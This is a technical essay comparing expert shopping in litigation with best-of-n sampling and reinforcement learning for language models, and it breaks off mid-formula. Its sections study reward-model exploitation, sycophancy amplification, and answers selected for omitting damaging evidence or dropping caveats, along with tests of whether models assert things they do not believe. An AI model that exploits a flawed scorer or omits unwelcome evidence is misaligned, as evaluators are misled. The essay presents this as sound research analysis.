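# Best-of-n Sampling, Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of the Expert-Shopping Analogy

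## Expert shopping and its likeness to best-of-n sampling

Expert shopping is the practice of consulting several experts on one question and presenting only the most favourable opinion. It is a common complaint about civil litigation, where each side hires its own expert witnesses. Best-of-n sampling is a way of getting better answers from a language model, the kind of AI system that underlies chatbots. Software draws several answers to the same question, scores them all and returns only the one with the highest score. Both procedures hide the answers that were not chosen, so they may share a problem. A court that hears the one favourable expert out of sixteen can end up badly misinformed even if that expert believes her testimony. Someone who reads only the top-scoring answer out of sixteen may be misled in the same way. The comparison may not fully extend to reinforcement learning, a family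 of training methods that also draw and score answers but then change the model itself.

### The practice and the rule that shelters it

*Trusting the experts* (Cridland, 2010) quotes an early description of expert shopping from the 1877 English case Thorne v. Worthing Skating Rink. The judge, Sir George Jessel, imagined a man who consults six experts and finds three in his favour and three against. The man asks the three who support him to give evidence, pays the others their fees "and leaves them alone". His opponent does the same. Jessel took all these opinions to be honest, but complained that the court still did not get the help it could expect from unbiased and fairly chosen experts.

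In US federal courts, a party has to identify the experts it expects to call at trial. Those experts generally have to write a report setting out their opinions and the data behind them, and the other side may question them under oath in a deposition before trial. But *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, part (b)(4)(D), ordinarily bars a party from using depositions or written questions to find out what an expert knows or thinks if the opponent hired that expert to prepare for the case and does not expect to call them at trial. There are exceptions for reports of medical examinations under Rule 35(b) and for "exceptional circumstances" that make it impracticable to get the same information by other means.

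*Expert Mining and Required Disclosure* (Gelbach, 2014) explains the reasons for the shield. Fairness requires access to the experts who testify, but access to everything else an opponent has gathered would discourage lawyers from investigating their own cases diligently, a concern that goes back to the Supreme Court's 1947 decision in Hickman v. Taylor. As a side effect, a party can keep hiring experts until one produces a helpful opinion, and the opponent will seldom learn about the others. Gelbach calls this expert mining, after the pejorative sense of "data mining" in the social sciences, where it means running analyses until one yields a result by chance.

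Some judges have refused to tolerate expert shopping. *Coates v. AC & S, Inc* (Schwartz, 1990) concerned a man who had died, allegedly of mesothelioma, a cancer that is hard to diagnose. Both sides had sent samples of his tissue to experts, and the defendants wanted to withhold the findings of those they did not plan to call. Schwartz, a federal district judge in Louisiana, held that the "shopping" of tissue samples was itself an exceptional circumstance, and ordered disclosure. He reasoned that if several other experts had examined the tissue without reaching a definite diagnosis, and none of them testified, the jurors would see an even split between the two sides and could draw the wrong conclusion. A federal court in Alabama rejected his reading in 2000, as Gelbach notes, and Schwartz's own court, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, has since described the rule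 as specifically protecting what non-testifying experts know and think.

How often parties shop for experts is unclear. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Party Expert Evidence*, Deller (2024) reviewed decades of complaints by English and Australian judges, including that party selection suppresses neutral and contrary opinions, and found no reliable data showing that the problem was acute. Gelbach would not find this very reassuring, at least for the United States, because the rule keeps unused opinions hidden and few courts would know about the practice even if it were common.

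### Gelbach's soil tests

Gelbach's main example is a lawsuit that turns on whether some soil is contaminated. If it is, the defendant is liable. Each expert runs one test. On clean soil the test has a 5 percent chance of finding contamination that is not there, a false positive. Suppose the soil is in fact clean and the plaintiff keeps commissioning tests. The chance that every one of n independent tests correctly comes out negative is 0.95 to the power n, so the chance of at least one false positive is

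1 − 0.95ⁿ.

With one test that is 0.05. With 15 tests it is 0.54, with 25 it is 0.72, and with 100 it is 0.99.

The defendant can also shop for experts when the soil really is contaminated. Gelbach supposes that the test misses true contamination a quarter of the time, so the chance of at least one false negative in n tests is 1 − 0.75ⁿ. Three tests give the defendant a 0.58 chance of a helpful result, ten give 0.94, and sixteen give 0.99. A side therefore needs far fewer experts when the error that helps it is the more common one. On these figures, a plaintiff with a bad case needs twenty experts on average to get one helpful error, while a defendant with a bad case needs four.

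Applying Bayes's rule to the same figures shows how much expert shopping weakens the evidence. Suppose a court initially thinks contamination is as likely as not, then hears one expert testify to a positive test. If the plaintiff commissioned only that test, the probability of contamination rises to about 0.94, because contaminated soil produces a positive 75 percent of the time and clean soil only 5 percent. If the plaintiff was prepared to commission fifteen tests and show the court any positive among them, contaminated soil would almost certainly have yielded one, but clean soil would also have yielded one more than half the time. The probability of contamination is then only about 0.65. With a hundred tests it is 0.50 to two decimal places, the same as before the testimony. Since the expert's testimony can be word for word the same in all three cases, a court that doesn't know about the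 other tests will arrive at 0.94 each time.

In Gelbach's formal model, when the stakes are high enough, each party hires experts one after another until it gets a helpful result, which it always does. The parties then spend a lot of money on testimony that gives the court no information.

All of this can happen when every expert is honest. Gelbach assumes that "any given expert testifies sincerely as to empirical findings". Each of the hundred soil scientists runs a sound test and reports the result. A few get a misleading result by chance, and the lawyer picks one of them.

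Gelbach also considers cases where nobody can repeat a test. Economists in an antitrust suit may all work from the same industry data, which was fixed before the litigation began. They can still disagree in good faith about statistical methods and which economic model suits the market, and a party can hire several and choose the report it likes best. The variation here comes from judgement rather than chance in measurement. Gelbach concedes that his analysis would need changes for such cases, but expects the basic points to still hold.

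### Why a duty of candour leaves the bias in place

Making witnesses tell the truth is not enough to prevent misleading testimony. English law goes a long way towards requiring honesty, since, as Cridland explains, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to whoever instructs or pays him. But all six of Jessel's experts could meet that standard in full, because those who gave evidence and those who went home all said what they honestly thought.

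Hiring sixteen experts to run one soil test each and calling the one with the best result is statistically identical to having a single expert run sixteen tests and report the best. But the opposing lawyer can ask the single expert, under oath, how many tests she ran. If she admits to sixteen, the court can exclude her testimony, because repeating a test until it gives the desired answer is not a reliable method under the Federal Rules of Evidence. When the tests are divided among sixteen experts, the one who testifies ran her only test properly and may not know that the other fifteen exist, so she has no wrongdoing to admit under cross-examination.

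The lawyer knows about the other fifteen, but has only a narrow duty. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers from offering evidence they know to be false, and Gelbach points out that the evidence here is true, since the testifying expert really did record a helpful result. A duty that applies to each statement separately cannot prevent the distortion that comes from selecting which statements the court hears. Reformers such as the judge Richard Posner have therefore proposed making the party, rather than the lawyer, disclose how many experts it consulted.

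### Language models, sampling and selection

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible answer. In this sense it is a policy, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines as a probability distribution over possible completions of a prompt. Sampling means drawing one answer according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A judge is whatever scores the answers: a human rater, a program that checks (for example) whether a sum is correct, or a reward model, which is a second model trained on examples to predict which answers people prefer. Best-of-n sampling means drawing n answers from a fixed policy and returning the one the judge scores highest. Reinforcement learning also draws and scores answers, but then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities,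 to make high-scoring answers more likely, and repeats the cycle many times. KL divergence measures how far either procedure has moved the distribution of answers from where it started. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, weighted by the new probabilities. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If a filter discards answers until one appears of a kind that the old policy produced half the time, the divergence is 0.69 nats; if the old policy produced that kind once in a thousand draws, it is 6.9 nats.

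Best-of-n is popular because it is simple. It needs no extra training and, as Lambert stresses, does not change the underlying model. He adds that chat products often use related techniques in their expensive "Pro" tiers, where the provider uses more computing power on each question. OpenAI reported that with WebGPT, an early model that looked things up on the web before answering, choosing the best of 64 answers beat the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts visited many more websites. But selection becomes impractical for large shifts. In OpenAI's work on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically moved the model about 10 nats from its starting point before the answers began to get worse by the standard that mattered. Reaching 10 nats by selection alone would take an n of around 60,000.

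Putting best-of-n and reinforcement learning on one scale makes them look like weaker and stronger versions of the same method, and some of the theory does too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a 2026 paper on why models tell people what they want to hear, derives closely parallel conditions under which best-of-n and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty each make an unwanted behaviour more frequent. Results like this make it tempting to stretch the expert-shopping comparison from selection to training.

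### Matching the parts

The comparison pairs the elements of the two procedures as follows.

| In litigation | In best-of-n sampling |
|---|---|
| The party that hires the experts | The selector: whoever runs the procedure and sets n |
| The party's sense of which opinion helps its case | The judge's scores |
| The experts' opinions | The n sampled answers |
| The court | The evaluator, who receives the final answer and must decide whether to rely on it |
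| The reports that the court never sees | The rejected samples |

The word "judge" can mislead here, because the "judge" in best-of-n sampling does the choosing and so belongs on the party's side of the comparison. The courtroom judge corresponds to the evaluator.

Gelbach's arithmetic also applies to best-of-n sampling if the draws are independent. Suppose a model answers yes in 5 percent of draws when asked whether a certain contract is enforceable, and the scoring favours yes. With 15 draws, there is a 54 percent chance that the evaluator reads a yes, and the evaluator cannot tell from that answer that the model rarely gives it.

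In one respect, best-of-n fits the soil-test model better than litigation does. Robertson, in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, replied to Gelbach that competent lawyers seldom draw experts at random, because they can predict what an expert will say from publications, earlier cases and word of mouth. He cites research on doctors who often testify in suits over birth injuries, only 21 percent of whom split their work nearly evenly between plaintiffs and defendants. He adds that each new expert costs many hours of fees and that the shopping might be discovered, so the lawyer picks one sympathetic or pliable expert and stops. Robertson therefore finds the likeness to repeated testing "rather weak" and prefers to speak of selection bias in general. His objections have much less force against best-of-n, where the answers are random draws from one distribution, another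 draw takes little compute, and nobody needs to predict what an answer will contain because the judge can read all n of them.

The analogy is weaker when it comes to motives. A litigant wants to win and would welcome a helpful opinion whether or not it was correct. Someone running best-of-n may want the truth, and may have a judge that is good at finding it. If a proof checker returns the one valid proof out of sixteen attempts, nobody has been misled. Problems arise when the score differs from the truth, as it does to some degree with any reward model that has learned from human preferences. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that a larger n is hazardous when the reward model is flawed, since more draws make it easier to find an answer that exploits the flaw. Expert shopping therefore resembles best-of-n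 with a bad judge much more closely than with a good one.

Best-of-n sampling also usually has no opposing side. In court, each side can call its own expert, so the jury at least sees that experts disagree. Robertson doubts that this helps much, because one expert per side makes a fringe view look as well supported as the mainstream one. An evaluator who receives a single answer from a single model does not see even that disagreement.

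### What the comparison assumes

For the legal diagnosis to carry over, three things have to hold of the sampled answers as they do of Gelbach's experts.

The opinions must be sincere. In Gelbach's example, only the selection goes wrong. The unseen reports are honest, and a court that read all of them would be well informed. Real experts may fall short of this. Schwartz remarked in his ruling that most experts lean towards the side that pays them, as far as their conscience allows. A language model's answer is sincere if what it asserts (its report) matches what the model represents as true according to some stated measurement (its belief). A sincere answer can still be false, just as an honest soil test can give a wrong result by chance. If the model's answers do not express its beliefs, biased selection is only part of the problem, and reading the rejected answers may not correct the evaluator's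 view.

The formula 1 − 0.95ⁿ also requires the experts to err independently. If all fifteen laboratories receive soil from the same mislabelled jar, they will all make the same error, and the other fourteen reports will add nothing to the first. The shopper then has no differing opinions to choose from. The court would also learn less from the unseen reports, because the laboratories' agreement about one bad jar would look like overwhelming confirmation. In best-of-n, all the answers come from a single set of weights, so they may share errors in the same way.

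Finally, consulting the experts must not change them. Gelbach's hundredth soil scientist has the same 5 percent error rate as his first. She has not learned which earlier findings were presented in court and which were paid for but never disclosed, and she has not adjusted her methods in response. It is doubtful that real experts meet this condition, since they may come to favour the side that hires them. Best-of-n meets it by construction, because the policy stays fixed however many answers the selector draws. In reinforcement learning, the scores from each round change the model's weights, so the next round's answers come from a changed model.

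## How best-of-n biases answers without changing the model

Best-of-n leaves the policy fixed, so all of its bias comes from the choice among the draws. This bias is unusually easy to calculate, because how often each answer reaches the evaluator depends only on the initial policy's probabilities, the judge's ranking and n.

### From n draws to one answer

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines best-of-n sampling as drawing n answers independently from the same distribution, scoring each and returning the one with the highest score.

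To find the distribution of the returned answer, imagine ranking everything the model might answer from the lowest score to the highest, with no ties. Take one answer, y. Let F be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower, so that F − F⁻ is the initial probability of y itself. The chance that all n draws score no higher than y is Fⁿ. That includes the cases where all n score strictly lower, which have probability (F⁻)ⁿ and in which y never came up. Removing them leaves

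probability of returning y = Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any model with a finite number of possible answers. Gelbach's 1 − 0.95ⁿ is the special case where F is 1 and F⁻ is 0.95.

Long answers are different from yes and no, because each exact wording has a minute probability and the scores form what is practically a continuous range. For that case Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, give a simpler expression:

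new probability = n × Qⁿ⁻¹ × initial probability,

where Q is the answer's score quantile, the share of the initial policy's draws that it outscores. Any of the n draws could be the one that produces the answer, hence the factor n, and the other n − 1 all have to score lower, hence Qⁿ⁻¹. With n = 64, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 34 times as likely as before. One at the 90th percentile, which most people would call a good answer by the judge's standard, becomes about twelve times less likely. An answer with a median score all but disappears.

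### No answer gains more than a factor of n

Q cannot exceed 1, so the multiplier n × Qⁿ⁻¹ cannot exceed n. The same limit holds when scores are not continuous, because the selector can only return an answer that came up, and the chance that an answer comes up at least once in n draws is at most n times its chance in one. If a model gives a certain answer once in a million draws, best-of-64 will return it at most 64 times in a million, however high the judge scores it. An answer the model never gives will never be returned. The limit also applies to whole classes of answers. In the contract example, best-of-15 raised the chance of a yes from 5 percent to 54 percent, a factor of about 11 where the maximum is 15.

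Best-of-n limits the damage a flawed judge can do. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures a judge's error by how often it disagrees with the true ranking of two ordinary draws from the initial policy. If the selected answer replaces one of those draws, the rate of disagreement can grow by at most a factor of n. A judge that misranks one ordinary pair in a thousand therefore misranks at most 6.4 percent of pairs that include the answer selected by best-of-64. At n = 1,000, the bound for this judge reaches 100 percent and guarantees nothing.

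The growth with n comes from rare answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) builds a worst case from answers that are unlikely under the initial policy and that the judge badly misjudges. These errors do little harm while n is small, because such answers rarely come up. Sriraman and Block propose a small change that stops the growth. The selector returns a random answer from the top 1/M of the draws, for some fixed M, instead of the single best one. No answer then becomes more than M times as likely as it was under the initial policy, however large n is.

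### The KL formula and its correction

The multiplier also gives the KL divergence of best-of-n from the initial policy: take its logarithm, log n + (n − 1) log Q, and average it over the answers that the selector returns. For a returned answer, Q is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of that largest number averages −1/n. The result is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | Highest possible multiplier | Share of initial draws that score high enough to become more likely | Chance that the judge prefers the returned answer to a fresh draw | KL formula, in nats |
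|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 26% | 88.9% | 1.20 |
| 64 | 64 | 6.4% | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.7% | 99.9% | 5.91 |

The fourth column is n/(n + 1), which Gui and colleagues derive along with the KL formula. They also show that, for the same KL divergence, no other policy can beat best-of-n's win rate with the judge by as much as one percentage point.

Researchers long treated the KL formula as exact. OpenAI gave it as exact for distributions in which no single answer has a probability above zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to calculate how far best-of-n had moved their models. But a language model chooses among a finite number of texts, so some answers do have a probability above zero, and Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely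 answers. Best-of-n returns the better-scoring one with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.91 at n = 1,000 and keeps rising. The true divergence levels off because further draws don't change the result once the better answer has been drawn. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the same bound with a different method that also covers other measures of divergence.

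The error is often negligible. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. For n = 64, that is less than 0.01 nats as long as no exact wording has a probability above about one in a million. This condition is plausible for an essay but certainly false for a yes-or-no question.

The two-answer model also shows that a low KL divergence can accompany a large effect. An evaluator who would have read the favoured answer half the time now reads it practically every time, yet the KL divergence is at most 0.69 nats. Gao and colleagues similarly note that, in optimization generally, a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter a model's behaviour while adding little KL divergence.

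### The winner's curse

Selection also makes the returned answer look better than it is, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose each answer has a true quality X, and the judge's score is X + Z, where Z is independent noise that averages zero. A single random answer's score is therefore right on average, but the top score out of sixteen is too high on average, because picking the highest score favors answers with positive noise.

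If quality and noise both follow normal distributions, Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of an answer with score s is

E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction at the end is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. Suppose quality and noise both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so that the fraction is one half. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, according to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026). The average winning score is therefore about 2.5, but the winner's expected quality is only 1.25. With four draws, the score would be about 1.46 and the quality 0.73. Going from four draws to sixteen therefore improves the answer by about half a point and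 inflates its score by another half point. An evaluator who knows n can estimate the inflation and subtract it.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in a related setting, where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. A model wrote four new versions at a time, and software scored them on a small set of questions and kept the best if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang then tested the winners on 600 new questions. In 72 first-round choices, the measured gain overstated the real one by an average of 9.1 percentage points when the small set had 16 questions, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. Their version of the noise model had predicted 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3, though its predictions for individual tasks could be off by several points. The candidates were instructions rather than answers, but the arithmetic of picking the best of several noisy scores is the same.

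### When more draws make the answer worse

With independent normal noise, the selected answer is overrated, but its true quality still improves as n grows. Gao and colleagues found that with real reward models, quality can eventually fall. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, calling them "gold" scores, and used its preference labels to train smaller reward models that selected the answers. As n grew, the gold score of the selected answers rose and then fell. Independent normal noise cannot produce this fall, so they concluded that the smaller models' errors must have some other structure. They attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike anything in the smaller models' training data.

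Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The judge's top answer was "A sponge" out of 10 samples and a description of a tornado out of 100. The judge gave the sponge 0.23 and the tornado 0.90, but their gold scores were 0.48 and −0.34. At n = 30,000 the top answer was a pothole, with a gold score slightly above the sponge's, so the gold model was fallible too. Gao and colleagues caution that single questions show a much messier pattern than the average over many.

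Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, offer an explanation for questions with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. With few draws the averages decide the contest and selection helps. With many draws the extremes decide it, and the more variable group has the higher extremes. If both groups' scores are normal, the wrong answers start to catch up at roughly

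n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, with c for correct and w for wrong. This is very sensitive to the spreads. If right answers lead by one point on average and have a standard deviation of 1, n* is about 7 when the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, and about 3,000 when it is 1.25. Someone who chooses n without knowing these figures can easily land on the wrong side.

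### Selecting the least candid answer

A soil test in Gelbach's example yields one result, positive or negative, and the scientist reports it. A language model's answer may run to several paragraphs, and two answers with the same conclusion can differ in how openly they state the evidence against it. The judge can therefore select answers for how they treat that evidence as well as for their conclusion.

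Suppose a company asks a model whether a supplier broke their contract by delivering late, and the file contains an email in which the company agreed to the delay. The model mentions the email in 98 percent of its draws and omits it in 2 percent. If the judge rewards clean, confident conclusions, the draws that omit the email will score highest, and the selector will return one whenever it is available. With 64 draws, the chance of at least one omission is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73 percent, so selection makes the omission 36 times as common. With n = 8 the chance is 15 percent, and with n = 1,000 an omission is practically certain. In general, selection makes a trait more common when the trait tends to accompany high scores, and a similar covariance condition applies to reinforcement learning.

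Many reward models favor confident answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them close to the state of the art, on answers to questions about mathematics and general knowledge. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some of the answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6 percent on average. A hedge differs from a damaging email, but a reward model that penalizes admissions of doubt could well penalize other unwelcome admissions.

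The hedges that such a judge filters out carry some information, though not much. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), answers that hedged without prompting were wrong 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 40.2 percent for the rest, but 75.3 percent of the wrong answers had no hedge. Some of the questions lacked a detail needed to answer them, and when models answered these, only 5.7 percent of the answers named an assumption or pointed out the gap. If each draw independently had that chance of containing a caveat, a judge that avoided caveats whenever possible would return one from two draws only when both had it, which would cut the share from 5.7 percent to 0.3. These figures cover many questions and models, however, and repeated draws on a single prompt may vary less.

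The answer that omits the email is hard to call honest in the way that a false positive from a sound soil test is honest. It may be sincere in the narrow sense that every sentence matches what the model represents as true, but an expert who knew about the email and didn't mention it would hardly be meeting the duty to help the court. The description of expert shopping as "biased but individually honest" starts to fail here, even though the model hasn't changed.

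The remedy also differs, because a duty of candour doesn't help against shopping among honest experts, whereas in best-of-n sampling a requirement on individual answers would help if the judge enforced it by giving omissions lower scores. Fein and colleagues show that a judge can be repaired in this way for hedges. They found a direction in the reward models' internal activations that separated hedged answers from direct ones. Removing it reduced the penalty on hedges, without any change to the policy that writes the answers. The reward models still scored the direct version higher when they could distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, but they now scored the hedged version higher when they could not.

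### Taking the selector away

Setting n to 1 in any of these formulas gives back the initial policy, as Beirami and colleagues point out, because the judge has only one draw to choose from. This holds however long the selector has been running. The scores determine which text the evaluator reads but don't change the weights, so the model that omitted the email in 2 percent of draws before the first use of best-of-64 still omits it in 2 percent after the millionth. Together, the 64 draws from any one run, including the winner, are also a fair sample of the initial policy's outputs.

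A selected answer can still have effects after the selector is removed. An evaluator may already have acted on it, and if it stays in the conversation, it becomes part of the next prompt. The model may respond differently to a prompt that already contains a confident case against the supplier. But the policy has not changed, so someone who asks the original question in a new conversation and samples one answer still has a 98 percent chance of reading about the email.

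## Whether n samples from one model are n sincere opinions

The expert-shopping comparison holds only if a language model's samples are sincere and their errors are independent. Both assumptions are doubtful even before any further training. Gelbach's hundred soil scientists each have their own test and their own opinion, whereas a hundred samples from a language model all come from one set of weights and may contradict one another.

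Suppose a supplement company asks a model whether a study supports the claim that its product improves sleep. Out of 100 samples, 20 say yes and 80 say no. If the judge favours yes, best-of-16 returns a yes with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97 percent. In the litigation version, 20 of the 100 experts honestly think the study supports the claim, and the company calls one of them. The model's split has at least three possible explanations. The model may be confident that the study doesn't support the claim, but something in the company's wording leads it to say yes one time in five. It may be unsure, with the split reflecting its uncertainty. Or each sample may contain a line of reasoning that reaches its own conclusion, so that the model has no settled view until it has reasoned.

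### Rival accounts of belief

Some writers deny that models believe anything. In *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023), an Undark essay, Bergstrom and Ogbunu replace "hallucination" with "bullshit", Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced with indifference to truth. According to Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, they define a model's bullshit by its designers' intent and insist that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, in Scientific American, similarly argues that ChatGPT never tries to represent the world, and so bullshits even when what it says is true. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "bullshit" as well, because they think metaphors taken from human minds don't help anyone understand a chatbot's factual errors.

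If models have no beliefs, none of the 100 samples is sincere, including the 80 "no" answers. Selecting among them can still mislead, just as reporting only a thermometer's highest readings can. But the legal diagnosis, that selecting among honest opinions creates a biased picture, no longer applies.

Liang and colleagues prefer a functional account. They attribute to a model an "effective belief", meaning how it internally represents reality, and estimate it by measurement. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether these are beliefs in the full sense.

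In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict what they do. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case, they asked a model 16 questions, some about probabilities and others about decisions or bets. They then checked whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the rest. With highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models did much worse. For a strong model, then, calling a sample insincere can mean specifically that its claim is out of line with the number that best predicts the model's other answers.

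*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter condition, that a state is a belief only if its function is to be true. A false belief is defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are good or bad according to how well they help it predict, so they aren't beliefs, even if they represent the world accurately. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give those states the function of being true and so turn them into beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues concede the difficulty that human raters can only reward what they take to be true.

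On this account, sincerity depends on a model's history. The same 100 answers could be sincere or insincere if they came from a model trained for truthfulness, but neither if they came from one trained only on text. The functional account is easier to apply because it gives researchers something to check, but whether a sample counts as sincere can depend on how they measure belief.

### Three ways to measure belief

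The most direct method is to ask a neutral question and look at the probabilities of the possible answers. Liang and colleagues pose a multiple-choice question and take the probability of the first token, the word or word fragment that begins the answer. Hofweber and colleagues propose a ratio for yes-or-no questions:

credence = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent)),

where credence means strength of belief, and assent and dissent include synonyms of yes and no. If a model gives 15 percent of its probability to some form of yes, 60 percent to some form of no and the rest to evasions, its credence is 0.15/0.75, or 0.2.

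Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, doubt that any such formula works. Answers like "probably" and "unlikely" express a degree of belief, and there is no obvious way to combine them with the probability of a plain yes. The probabilities also shift with the wording of the question. Asking whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club* can give a different figure from asking whether it is true that he did.

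A further problem in testing sincerity is that the answer to the neutral question is itself a report. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio measures only revealed belief and fails for a model that has learned to lie. If the model says yes to the supplement company and no to a neutral questioner, it has given two conflicting reports. Treating the second as its belief is reasonable, because the neutral question gives no hint of which answer would please the questioner, but it is still an assumption.

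Linear probes use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, rather than its answers. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) feed a model simple true and false statements, average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and the position of a new statement's activations along it indicates whether the model represents the statement as true.

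Probes provide some of the best evidence that a model can assert what it does not represent as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures, using 300 in-character answers for each. The copies stayed in character in 98 percent of answers to questions about their identity. The researchers then probed false statements that the figures would have believed, such as that an invisible aether transmits light. Training had raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. When the researchers put such a claim into a copy's earlier answer and then challenged the claim, the copy defended it only 14 percent of the time.

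But the probes could be tracking something other than belief, such as how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to appear in text, as Sturgeon and colleagues point out. Researchers also tend to train probes on plain facts, such as which country a city is in. Probes may be less reliable on much less clear-cut questions, such as whether a study supports a marketing claim.

A third method is to draw many answers and measure how often they agree. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) states the underlying assumption that a confident model gives consistent answers. In Keeling and Street's example, a model names David Fincher as the director of Fight Club in 95 of 100 trials, and a researcher would infer that its confidence is about 95 percent. By this measure, the model's credence that the study supports the supplement claim is 0.2.

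How often a model gives a particular answer depends partly on settings the user chooses. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. Suppose a model gives one-word answers, with a 20 percent probability of yes and 80 percent of no at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 it says yes about 6 times in 100, and at temperature 2 about 33 times. Some software also draws only from the most likely words, adding words in order of probability until their total passes a threshold. With a threshold of 70 percent at temperature 1, yes would never appear, because no alone passes it. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 and no threshold, since these settings preserve the probabilities the model learned in training. Even then, they find no positive account of why the frequencies should reveal a belief.

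Agreement among samples is also a poor test of sincerity, because the test uses the samples to infer the model's belief when their sincerity is what is in question. A model that misreported its belief the same way every time would look perfectly confident.

Combining several measurements is safer than trusting one. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, a single request for a probability recovered more than 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. But their questions gave the models little reason to misreport. Even in the werewolf game, the model took the viewpoint of a player who was not the werewolf. The measurements might diverge if the prompt came from a company that clearly wanted the answer to be yes.

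### Returning to the 20 and the 80

Smolin and Wilder also ran an experiment that suggests how to distinguish the three explanations of the split. They had two models reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Someone could do the same with the supplement study by asking a neutral question in a new conversation and again after the reasoning in each of the 100 samples.

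| Explanation of the split | Credence in a new conversation | Credence after each sample's reasoning | The 20 yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's wording draws out a yes that the model does not believe | Near 0 | Near 0 in every sample | Insincere |
| The model is unsure | About 0.2 | About 0.2 in every sample | They assert something that the model considers unlikely |
| Each line of reasoning reaches its own conclusion | About 0.2 on average | High in the 20, low in the 80 | Sincere, if the belief belongs to the single conversation |

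The third column needs careful interpretation because once a text contains an argument for yes, a yes may be the most likely continuation regardless of what the model represented as true beforehand. A high credence after the reasoning could therefore reflect consistency with the text rather than a changed belief. A probe would help check which it is.

The second row is a problem for the analogy even though it involves no pressure from the company. A model with a credence of 0.2 could say "probably not" every time, which would leave the selector no yes to choose. If it instead says a flat yes in a fifth of samples and a flat no in the rest, the yeses misstate its belief and the noes overstate its doubt. An honest expert who was 20 percent confident would not testify without qualification that the study supports the claim.

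### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues devised a measure of how closely a model's claims follow its beliefs, mainly to compare models before and after training. It needs two figures for each of many statements: the model's belief p, a probability between 0 and 1 that the statement is true, and its explicit claim y, which is 1 if the model says the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. The index is

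BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the point-biserial correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient for the case where one of the two variables takes only two values. It works out as

r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q)).

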